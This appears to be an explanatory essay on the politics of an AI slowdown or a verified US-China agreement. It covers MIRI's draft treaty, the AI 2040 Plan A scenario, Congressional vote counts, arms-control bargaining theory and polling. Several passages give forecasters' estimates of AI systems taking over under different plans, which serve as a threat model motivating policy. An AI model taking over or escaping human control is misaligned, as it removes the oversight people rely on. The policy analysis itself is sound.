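# Building political support for an AI slowdown or a verified international AI agreement

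## What would a slowdown or a verified AI agreement ask people to give up?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. A few companies, mostly in the United States and China, do this work. Many of them openly aim to build superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Some researchers fear that companies will build it before anyone knows how to make it reliably pursue the goals its makers intend (the alignment problem), and that human extinction could follow. Others worry more about mass unemployment, or about a few people gaining enormous power. People with each of these worries have called for a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops development.

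A country can slow down AI development alone, or it can agree with its rivals that all of them will. In a verified agreement, the parties can check one another's compliance. Scott Alexander, a writer who contributed to one of the proposals below, argues in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that each side should come out ahead under such an agreement even if it expects the other to cheat as hard as it can. For AI, checking compliance mostly means finding and monitoring chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the largest data centers that house them are hard to hide.

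### Four rungs of rising cost

The least demanding measures are reporting and testing. Developers tell a government how they train and test their strongest models, report accidents, and let outsiders examine a model before release. A handful of companies give up some privacy and staff time soon after the law takes effect, and hardly anyone else notices. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends transparency rules along with research on verification technology and diplomatic groundwork, but it also recommends extending the American lead over China, so a person can support reporting and testing without wanting a slowdown. Companies give up more as they disclose more, though. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, called on AI companies to publish basically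 everything about how they train models. A company that did so would give its competitors much of what it knows.

Giving a government the power to block models would cost more, and the cost is harder to predict. A company with a finished model has already spent the training money, and every month of waiting is a month of lost sales. How much it loses depends on how often officials use the power, which nobody can know when the law passes. Customers would also get products later, but they would notice only when officials held back something they were waiting for. Kokotajlo also suggests limiting how companies divide their computing power, with perhaps 80 percent for serving customers and 20 percent for research. Today's users might even gain from that rule, but it would slow the development of the next generation of models.

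Within weeks, a national pause would visibly hurt investors in half-built data centers, companies whose share prices assume better models next year, and a military that counts on a technological edge. How much of that edge the United States would lose is disputed. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated in 2025 that an American pause might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress largely relies on American progress and would slow as well. If that is right, a pause would shrink the American lead much less than it seems. Chips would also keep accumulating while nobody trained with them, and Kokotajlo warns that a race that resumed after a failed deal could run on ten or even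 a hundred times as much computing power.

The most demanding option is a set of limits shared by the United States and China and verified by inspection. It adds foreign inspectors in commercial data centers, exposure of trade and military secrets, and an open-ended commitment. It also removes the worst drawback of a national pause, since the rival stops too. A defense official might therefore prefer shared limits to a national pause, while a chip company would probably prefer the pause. Verification is cheap by the industry's standards. Kokotajlo's group estimates that the initial hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars, and that verification would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

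### Greenblatt's plans

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, ranks strategies by how much political will they need and how much lead time they give for safety work. Plan A requires strong international cooperation and gives about ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C needs only a leading AI company willing to use its own head start of two to nine months for safety work. In Plan D, there is little institutional concern, and a small team inside a company works with limited computing power. Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, in which almost nobody tries and the useful work is to raise political will.

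Greenblatt's estimates of the chance that AI systems take over ranged from 7 percent under Plan A to 75 percent under Plan E. Greenblatt has since raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent, compared with about 45 percent for Plan D. These are one forecaster's judgments, and such a large revision within a year suggests they are imprecise. In 2025 Greenblatt advised working mainly on Plans C and D, which need no treaty or act of Congress.

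The letters cause confusion, because the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that Greenblatt helped to write, reuses them with partly different meanings.

| Plan | Greenblatt, 2025 | *AI 2040*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | International cooperation; about ten years | A deal with China to slow down together |
| B | US government secures one to three years | Sabotage of rival projects to buy time |
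| C | Leading company spends a lead of two to nine months | Roughly the same: "burn the lead" |
| D | Small team inside a company, few resources | Race to superintelligence |
| E | Almost no effort | Not used |
| S | Not used | Shut it all down |

### The MIRI draft agreement

MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is the most demanding of the three documents. It contains treaty articles with a commentary on each. A coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress toward superintelligence until the safety problem is solved, potentially for decades.

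The draft's central cap is on training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on a chip). It prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer must submit its code and data beforehand and get written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Smaller runs need no permission. The cap on further training of existing models is 10^23 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, three times the 10^24 cap, and between 50 and 100 models had exceeded that cap by then. The draft would therefore push new general-purpose training back below the 2025 level, but people could keep using existing models.

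To enforce the cap, governments would have 120 days to bring every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Running well, the largest cluster allowed outside monitoring would perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. It would reach the lower training threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24.

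A cap on computing power alone would weaken over time, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, after five years a training run at the cap would match a run of about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP using the old methods, a 243-fold gain. They therefore propose restricting research too. The restrictions would cover work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across unmonitored sites, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. A technical body would decide which of this work to ban and which to allow with monitoring. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

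Inspectors would check the research ban by interviewing scientists, tracking where former AI researchers work, and placing auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get protection and asylum. The authors think this monitoring is feasible because the top companies employ only around 5,000 technical staff. A country would have to open a suspect site to inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. If diplomacy and sanctions failed to stop a violator, the draft authorises "protective actions", including military strikes on AI hardware.

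Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up beneficial AI capabilities, cede the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, risk leaking sensitive information through inspections, and open some paths to authoritarian abuse. They also concede that the political will for it does not exist. Waiting would require people to give up more. The draft restricts training but mostly leaves the running of existing models alone, because they judged that the models of August 2025 could not obviously do much to advance superintelligence themselves. Once companies have trained a model that can, governments would have to police its use as well, and ordinary customers would have to give something up too.

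### "AI 2040: Plan A"

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published its scenario in July 2026 as a recommendation. It is a year-by-year story in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". In Axios' *First look* (2026), co-author Thomas Larsen said the aim was to spread the transition over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

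In the story, a new American administration makes a deal with China in 2029. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace existing chips through sales records, and move them into data centers that each side's auditors can enter. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a covert project using the remaining 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to become decisive. Existing companies keep training and selling models below a capability ceiling. Both countries raise the ceiling at the same rate until the mid-2030s, when they pause at systems about as capable as the best human experts. For some years, those systems work on alignment inside data centers built to contain them.

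Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox four principles behind the design, each of which requires someone to give something up: buy time, make AI research fully transparent, spread the technology widely, and keep the whole thing reversible. Full transparency would end trade secrets in AI research. Wide diffusion would, by design, let rival companies and countries catch up with the leaders. To keep the deal reversible, the parties would destroy the data centers built under it if it collapsed, so anyone who finances one risks losing it.

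In this scenario, the public gives up very little growth. The economy grows by about 85 percent a year in 2032–33, and nations later cap growth at one doubling a year. Only 8 percent of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, with a citizens' dividend to live on. The slowdown does not cause that job loss, which would presumably come sooner without it, but a politician who campaigned for Plan A would still have to defend a future with so few jobs. The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent even if it does.

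MIRI's draft would require giving up the next models, perhaps for decades, while the main sacrifices under Plan A are secrecy and the lead in AI. The AI Futures Project considered a full shutdown, which it calls Plan S, but rejected it as unstable and hard to reach agreement on.

### The case that the price is too high

Many opponents reject the premise. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin, and described a deep divide between people who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and people who don't. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Lee in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Mowshowitz thinks the plan deserves serious work, but agrees that anyone who doubts superintelligence is coming soon should oppose it. If Lee is right, MIRI's cap would do damage by immediately restricting ordinary commercial models, while Plan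 A's ceiling might restrict almost nothing and the waste would come from inspections and giving up secrets.

If AI is as powerful as its makers expect, a ten-year delay in developing it could mean that a cure arrives ten years late, after many of the people who needed it have died. Those losses are close to certain, and opponents weigh them against a reduction in a risk that nobody can measure. Alexander, who supports Plan A, calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets" and adds that a long delay prolongs exposure to dangers that AI might reduce, such as engineered pandemics. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers" and that nobody enjoys the abundance without first avoiding the risks. He also argues that a freeze at today's capabilities would still transform the economy over 20 years. This is a decent reply to concerns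 about growth in general, but it does little for patients whose treatment depends on the models that a freeze rules out.

The objection that the US would lose its lead is harder to answer, because both proposals concede that it would. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, and Dave Friedman observes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that these are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. An American who thinks Chinese primacy in AI would be as dangerous as misaligned AI has a coherent reason to refuse them.

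People would also have to accept more state power. Under MIRI's draft, officials would register every sizeable cluster of chips, monitor scientists' employment, and punish people for funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That argument can persuade only readers who already expect superintelligence. Plan A's inspections are less intrusive, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the deal contains no decision procedures. The scenario describes in detail how governments would see all computing power, but a citizen worried about abuse will also want to know who decides what happens next.

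Much of the disagreement depends on how likely people think an AI takeover is under Plan D. Greenblatt's revised estimates imply that moving from Plan D to Plan A cuts that risk by a little over half. For someone who puts the risk at 45 percent, this is a reduction of 26 percentage points, which looks worth almost any economic cost. Someone who puts it at 0.5 percent would see a reduction of about 0.3 points, and may reasonably prefer earlier medical advances and a lead in AI.

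### Approval, salience and a support base

A person who tells a pollster that AI should slow down is expressing approval, which requires no effort or sacrifice. Salience is how much the issue matters to that person when they vote, donate or contact an official. A support base is the voters, organised groups, officials and companies that will put in effort or accept losses to get a measure passed.

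In 2025, many Americans were concerned about AI, but few named it as the country's most important problem. When YouGov asked directly in June, 43 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. When Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, about 1 percent mentioned AI. The organised effort was also small, with around 500 people worldwide working on the governance side of AI safety, most of them as researchers. The technology industry and its allies had the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists working on the European Union's digital rules alone.

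## Whose agreement would such a measure need?

Support for a measure matters once it reaches the people who can approve or reject it. In the United States, who those people are depends on the measure's legal form. In the Congress elected in November 2026, for example, a treaty with China would need the votes of at least eleven Republican senators, while the same deal sent to both chambers as an ordinary bill would need four.

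### Five legal routes

Congress can slow AI development at home by passing a statute. For a deal with China, a president has three options. A treaty needs only the Senate's approval. A congressional-executive agreement needs the approval of both chambers, as any law does. An executive agreement rests on authority the president already holds. Companies or governments can also sign a voluntary accord, which has no legal force.

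| Route | Votes it needs | How fast | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | House majority, 60 senators in practice, and the president's signature (or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto) | Days in an emergency; usually months or years | Congress, with another statute; courts, by striking it down |
| Senate treaty | Two-thirds of the senators present | Months to years after signing | The president, by withdrawing |
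| Congressional-executive agreement | Same as a statute | Months; less if Congress has promised a quick vote | The president, by withdrawing; Congress, by repealing it |
| Executive agreement | None | As soon as negotiators agree | Any later president, at once |
| Voluntary accord | None; each participant decides | Weeks | Any participant, at any time |

Treaties are much easier to leave than to make. George W. Bush took the United States out of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without a Senate vote, though lawyers still disagree about whether a president may do that alone. A statute is harder to undo because repeal faces the same hurdles as passage.

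A deal with China would probably need a statute even if the president made it as an executive agreement, because such an agreement cannot by itself spend money or forbid a private company to train a model. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), point out that agreements which skip formal ratification may still need majorities in Congress to carry them out. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 also stops presidents from limiting American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress. Nobody has yet had to decide whether a data center is an armament. Richard Nixon sent a five-year limit on missile launchers to both chambers of Congress in 1972, so arms control has a precedent for seeking approval from both.

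The Senate took seven months to approve New START, a 2010 nuclear treaty with Russia, after Barack Obama submitted it, and that was quick for a treaty. MIRI thought a Chinese company would catch up in less time than that if America paused AI development, so a president who paused before the Senate voted would risk losing the American lead. Congress can shorten the wait by promising in advance to vote a deal up or down without amendments, as it did for trade in 1974. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988), by the political scientist Robert Putnam, describes the bargain behind that promise. Congress had refused to honour part of an earlier trade deal, and foreign governments had grown wary of American promises. In return for giving up amendments, legislators got a system of committees through which industry could advise the negotiators. Chip companies would presumably ask for the same role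 in negotiations over AI.

Voluntary accords don't need approval from Congress, and seven American AI companies signed one with the White House in July 2023. But competitors who agree to hold back products risk an antitrust case, so a voluntary slowdown might still need some reassurance from the government.

### Counting votes in the new Congress

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. The House will have 260 Democrats and 173 Republicans, with two Louisiana seats going to runoffs on December 12 (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats, counting two senators who caucus with the party (Hanson, 2026, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*).

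A bill needs 218 votes in the House, so Democrats could pass one there even if 42 of their members voted no. In the Senate, ending debate on a bill takes 60 votes, and a minority can refuse to end it (a filibuster). Mesa (2026), in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*, points out that 41 senators can therefore block a bill that a majority supports. Even if every Democrat voted for a slowdown bill, it would need four Republican votes to reach 60.

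If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him: 290 representatives and 67 senators.

| Measure | Republicans needed in the House | Republicans needed in the Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Statute or congressional-executive agreement, with the president's signature | 0 | 4 |
| The same, if Democrats abolish the filibuster | 0 | 0 |
| Statute over a veto | 28 to 30, depending on Louisiana | 11 |
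| Treaty | No House vote | 11 |

These counts assume that every senator votes and no Democrat defects, and the second assumption is optimistic. *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?* (Greene, 2026) quotes the political scientist Gregory Wawro, who doubts that all the Democrats will vote "in lockstep". The party took nine of its seats from Republicans, and *Mary Peltola unseats Republican Sen. Dan Sullivan in Alaska* (Altimari and Lesniewski, 2026) lists seats in Texas, Mississippi and Kansas among them. Senators from those states may not want to defend a vote to halt an industry. If ten Democrats voted no, a bill would need 14 of the 44 Republican senators, and a veto override would need 21.

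Democrats could end the filibuster with 51 votes, but they disagree about whether to, and their leader, Chuck Schumer, has not committed himself. Ending it might not help much. Trump's veto could make even sweeping reform ineffective until 2029, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). Budget bills already need only 51 senators, but there are strict limits on what they may contain. A tax on very large training runs might fit those limits, though an outright ban probably would not, and Trump could veto either.

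The president is therefore the most important veto point (a stage at which one person or body can stop a measure) for the next two years. If Trump supported a bill, its backers would not need the seven more Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans required to override a veto. An international agreement would need the president however many members of Congress supported it, because Congress could impose a national pause over a veto but cannot negotiate with China.

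### Putnam's two-level game

A president who did negotiate would have to bargain both with other governments and at home, which Putnam calls a two-level game. Negotiators from each country reach a tentative agreement (Level I), and then each negotiator's own side decides whether to accept it (Level II). A government's win-set is the range of agreements that would pass at Level II, and a deal is possible only where the two governments' win-sets overlap.

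Level II can be a Senate vote, but Putnam also includes any informal process that a deal depends on. Unions, for example, can wreck an austerity program by refusing to cooperate, and Japan's military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A one-party state also has a Level II, though outsiders may find it hard to see whose approval is needed.

A small win-set helps a negotiator who wants better terms. During the Panama Canal talks, American officials repeatedly told the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But a small win-set also makes failure more likely and other governments nervous. Putnam distinguishes cheating from "involuntary defection", in which a leader makes a promise in good faith but cannot get it ratified at home. Chinese negotiators would have to worry about both, since an American president who sincerely promised to cap training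 might still lose the vote in the Senate.

The following example uses invented numbers. Two governments are discussing an equal cut in the computing power that each country uses to train AI, from 0 (no cut) to 100 (a complete stop). The range of cuts that each government could get approved at home depends on how much inspection comes with them.

| Inspection rights | US could approve | China could approve | Overlap |
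|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10–30 | 40–70 | None |
| Declared data centers only | 20–60 | 45–65 | 45–60 |
| Any site, at 24 hours' notice | 30–50 | 55–65 | None |

Without inspection, Congress accepts only shallow cuts, because a secret Chinese project could exploit deep ones. China's leaders reject shallow cuts because these would preserve the American lead. Inspecting declared data centers makes cheating riskier, so the deepest cut Congress will accept doubles from 30 to 60. The smallest cut China will accept also rises a little, since its leaders want more in exchange for letting foreigners in. If inspectors can go anywhere, the American maximum falls to 50, because the military and the AI companies object to Chinese inspectors. China's minimum rises again and passes the American maximum, so no cut is acceptable to both sides.

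More inspection can therefore make a deal possible, but too much can prevent one. This is a good reason to research ways to verify what chips are doing without exposing the code they run. Such methods would let each side accept larger cuts without more intrusive inspection.

The approval route also affects which deals are possible. Suppose that, with declared sites open to inspection, the 60th most willing senator would accept a cut of 60, but the 67th only 48. Choosing a treaty, which needs the 67th senator's support, would shrink the overlap from 45–60 to 45–48. An American president who wanted a shallow cut might welcome that. If the 67th senator would accept at most 40, no deal would be possible.

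All of these ranges depend on what people expect to happen without an agreement. Ratifiers choose between the proposed text and no deal, and Putnam argues that those who would lose little from no deal are harder to satisfy. Sceptics about superintelligence expect to lose little, while someone who thinks the race will probably end in catastrophe may accept quite bad terms. Persuading legislators of the danger could therefore widen a win-set without any change to the text.

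An international deal can also create support that a domestic bill lacks. At a 1978 summit in Bonn, Jimmy Carter promised to end the controls on American oil prices that Congress had kept in place, while Germany and Japan promised to stimulate their economies. A minority in each government already wanted to make its own country's concession, and the foreign concessions helped those minorities win. Putnam thinks the policies very probably would not have changed as they did without the deal. Chinese restraint could similarly help American supporters of an AI slowdown. A senator who would never vote for an American pause might vote for a shared one, so the most demanding measure might not be the hardest to pass.

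### Organised losers and unorganised winners

The groups that care most about an agreement have the most influence on its ratification, especially when a few of them bear most of the costs or get most of the benefits. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If a slowdown cost five companies $10 billion each and was worth $200 to each of 340 million Americans, the companies would lose $50 billion and the public would gain $68 billion. But each company could sensibly spend hundreds of millions on lobbying, while a citizen would get the same $200 whether or not she spent an evening writing to her senator. Most people therefore leave the work to others, while a small group with a lot at stake finds it much easier to organise.

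In *Political Organization*, the political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted policies by who bears the costs and who gets the benefits. The costs of a slowdown would fall heavily on a few actors, while the benefits would be spread widely. Wilson thought such measures usually fail unless a "policy entrepreneur" takes up the public's side, attracts attention and puts the industry on the defensive. Ralph Nader did this for car safety in the mid-1960s. After General Motors hired detectives to investigate him, its president apologised before a Senate committee, and Congress passed a federal safety law within months.

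Bundling can also work. In 1986, Congress abolished many tax breaks that organised groups had defended for years, and cut tax rates in the same bill. A lobby that wanted its own tax break back had to oppose the whole package. Putnam quotes Representative Lynn Martin, who disliked parts of the bill but said the alternative was "the death of tax reform".

Slowdown advocates can copy the tactics, but the circumstances are harder to reproduce. Car buyers got safer cars and taxpayers got lower rates fairly soon, whereas the main benefit of a successful slowdown would be a disaster that never happens, which people can't see. Olson's argument also depends on the public benefiting from the slowdown. If opponents are right that the public would lose too, the companies' lobbying would protect the public's diffuse interest as well as their own.

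### Why hawks pay less for arms control

Kreps and colleagues think that a dove could have visited China in 1972, as Nixon did, but would have had to make more concessions to win support for the trip. They call these extra concessions the ratification premium. Their view differs from the popular one that only a hawk like Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone.

Their model starts from what a politician wants: resources left over after military spending, and a good share of whatever the two countries are competing for. If the home country spends a fraction *m* of its resources on the military and the foreign country spends *f*, the politician's payoff is

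(1 − *m*) + *g* × *m* / (*m* + *f*)

where *g* is higher for hawks. To see how this works, suppose that both countries spend 0.2 and a treaty would cut both to 0.1. A hawk with a *g* of 0.8 gets 1.20 without the treaty, 1.30 if both sides comply, and about 1.17 if the foreign country cheats and stays at 0.2. A dove with a *g* of 0.45 gets 1.025, 1.125 and 1.05. The hawk would sign only if he expected the other side to comply. The dove comes out ahead even if the other side cheats, so her signature tells legislators nothing about whether the treaty is safe.

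A dove can get around this by finding an endorser. In the model, the president and a few defense specialists in Congress know whether the adversary will comply, but the legislator with the deciding vote does not. A hawkish specialist can vouch for the treaty and demand something from the president in return, usually military spending that the treaty does not cover. The endorsement is informative even if everyone knows about the deal, because the specialist would have demanded more to vouch for an unsafe treaty.

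Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of nuclear agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president. For SALT I in 1972, Nixon promised to fund a submarine and a bomber, which Henry Kissinger said the administration was "determined to do anyway". For SALT II, Carter needed the support of Sam Nunn, a hawkish Democratic senator who wanted defense spending to rise by 4 to 5 percent in real terms rather than the 3 percent Carter had requested. Carter agreed to about 4 percent in December 1979, but he withdrew the treaty after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month. George W. Bush got the Moscow Treaty of 2002 through the Senate with hardly any concessions. New START made similar cuts, but Obama committed $85 billion over ten years to modernizing the nuclear arsenal before the Senate approved the treaty.

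Two pairs of cases are not many, and the cases in each pair differed in other ways. Relations with Russia were worse in 2010 than in 2002, and New START came with newly negotiated inspection rules that senators could criticize, while the Moscow Treaty relied on older ones. The model also cannot distinguish hawks from partisan legislators who simply want to deny the president a victory. Still, the archival detail on Carter and Nunn is persuasive because it shows the two men bargaining over a percentage.

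In AI policy, a dove is someone who would have the United States slow down even if China did not. Anyone who has campaigned for a unilateral American pause will find it hard to convince a wavering senator that a deal with China is safe. A senator known for distrusting China would be much more convincing.

Winning support for an AI treaty would probably take more concessions than for a missile treaty. Few interest groups engage directly with arms control, as Kreps and colleagues acknowledge, whereas trade deals attract many lobbies, each of which may need something in return. AI looks more like trade in this respect. A president who signed MIRI's draft would also have much less to offer. Carter and Obama could offer weapons that their treaties didn't restrict, but MIRI's draft would restrict chips, training and research together. Kreps and colleagues also expect political polarisation to increase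 the concessions needed and push presidents toward executive agreements, which the next president can cancel.

### Security agencies and foreign governments

In the nuclear cases, every president also had to win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. Kreps and colleagues consider their backing necessary for ratification, though not always sufficient. The chiefs would have a larger stake in an AI deal, because the armed forces use commercial AI models and the agreement could limit future ones. Intelligence agencies would have to tell senators whether they could detect a secret Chinese project, and few senators would vote for the deal if the agencies said they couldn't.

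Plan A's joint American and Chinese control of new chips would also need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Securing Taiwan's cooperation would be especially delicate because China claims the island as its territory. Other allies could undermine a deal by hosting the training runs it forbids, so countries with cheap power and large data centers, such as the Gulf states, would need a reason to join.

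In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders make the decision. They do not need to win 67 votes, as a US president does in the Senate, but they would still need the military and security services to admit foreign inspectors. They would also need officials who had spent years building a domestic AI industry to accept limits on that industry.

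## What does the public want, and how firm is that wish?

Most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly. In an AP-NORC poll, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent thought it was too slow, as Ortutay and Sanders reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. A senator deciding how to vote on a slowdown would also want to know how many people would still support it after hearing its drawbacks, and how many would remember the vote at the next election.

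### What people say they would give up

Support is high for regulation in general, which requires respondents to give up nothing. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults in March, found that 74 percent said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69 percent a year earlier. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026), a survey of 1,330 citizens in February and March, found that 65 percent said the government had done "too little". But someone who wants labels on deepfakes could give the same answers as someone who wants to stop frontier training.

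Slower development is the mildest drawback that pollsters name. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while only 9 percent preferred developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*). Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in technology and so had little reason to exaggerate support for caution.

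The wording probably raised support, though. Gallup asked about *maintaining* rules, and respondents may have assumed that adequate rules already existed. People who think AI is moving too fast may also see slower development as a benefit. When the advocacy group Demand Progress asked about *more* oversight, even if it slowed progress, 57 percent were in favour (*Multiple Polls Show Americans Support Government AI Rules*, 2025). The two polls had different samples, so wording may not explain the whole difference.

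Advocacy groups have done much of the polling on pauses and bans. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, reported in October 2025 that 64 percent of adults wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it was proven safe. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a memo from the advocacy group Public Citizen, cites that figure. When the institute also asked about "expert-level AI," 40 percent wanted to halt its development until it was proven controllable and safe, and 17 percent wanted it never to be developed.

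In September 2026 Data for Progress, a progressive polling organisation, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68 percent supported the bill and 25 percent opposed it.

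A poll that offers only support or opposition can't show whether people would prefer something milder. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June poll by the AI Policy Institute, a group that favours regulation, in which 1,007 likely voters chose between pairs of policies. One option was a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 percent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to the ban by 66 percent to 21. Support for the ban was three times as high when the only alternative was no regulation, so many of the 68 percent who backed the Sanders-Casar bill would probably accept a milder policy.

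A supporter of a pause could reasonably object to that comparison. The institute described its standards as preventing AI from being used to make bioweapons or escaping human control, and nobody yet knows how to write a standard that guarantees AI will stay under human control. If such standards existed, there would be much less need for a ban. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Taken literally, that condition could stop frontier development for years. But some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads out, so 82 percent is probably too high.

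Public support for AI regulation can survive counterarguments. *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Program for Public Consultation, 2025) reports a 2025 University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults. Respondents received a briefing and the strongest arguments on each side, which experts from both camps had checked. Between 59 and 69 percent found the arguments against regulating AI systems that make important decisions convincing, but 79 percent still wanted such systems to pass a government test before use, about the same as in 2024.

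The Maryland researchers also asked about a treaty banning weapons that choose and fire on targets without human control, with an international agency to enforce it. Support was 74 percent, down from 81 percent in 2024. This was the closest any of these surveys came to asking about a verified agreement. But such weapons are easier to oppose than better chatbots, and respondents heard each argument once, without months of advertising from an industry trying to defeat the treaty.

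### When the question mentions China

Support for caution is much less reliable when a question says that China could take the lead. In Balara's *Fox News Poll* (2025), a December 2025 survey of 1,001 registered voters, 8 in 10 preferred careful development to manage risks and 2 in 10 preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. A 2024 AI Policy Institute poll covered by TIME also found large majorities against racing. But ITIF (2024), a think tank generally wary of technology regulation, reported on a similar choice in which 43 percent preferred staying at the frontier and 35 percent preferred responsible development.

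To choose caution in the ITIF question, respondents had to accept responsible development "even if" it let countries like China take the lead. The Fox News question mentioned China only as a reason to go fast, so respondents could choose caution without conceding that the United States would fall behind. Opinion has changed since 2024, but the conflict between caution and staying ahead remains. In a Politico poll in September 2026, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind (Goddard, *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, 2026).

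Americans disagree about how much it matters that their country leads in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43 percent called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, 34 percent somewhat important, and 22 percent not too or not at all important. Thirty-six percent thought China was ahead, and 12 percent thought the United States was. The belief that China is ahead might reduce support for a shared freeze as well as a national pause, because people who hold it could expect a freeze to lock in China's lead.

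A verified agreement is meant to remove the danger of falling behind, so it could be more popular than a national pause. The polling on cooperation mostly concerns friendly countries, so it is little guide to support for a deal with China. The AI Policy Institute found 55 percent support and 26 percent opposition for coordinating standards with allies. In Gallup's survey, 42 percent wanted to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a few close allies, and 14 percent alone.

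The table gives the party splits. An asterisk marks a poll by an advocacy group or a politically aligned organisation.

| Source | Position | Alternative | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | About right, or too much | 65% | 77% | 53% |
| Vigers and Lall | Keep safety rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI quickly with fewer rules | 80% | 88% | 79% |
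| AI Policy Institute* | Mandatory safety standards | No regulation | 78% | 82% | 77% |
| Common Dreams* | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Oppose the bill | 68% | 72% | 63% |
| Program for Public Consultation | Treaty against autonomous weapons, with an enforcing agency | Oppose, after hearing both sides | 74% | 77% | 75% |
| Pew Research Center | US leadership in AI is extremely or very important | Less important | 43% | 34% | 54% |

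### Who should make the rules?

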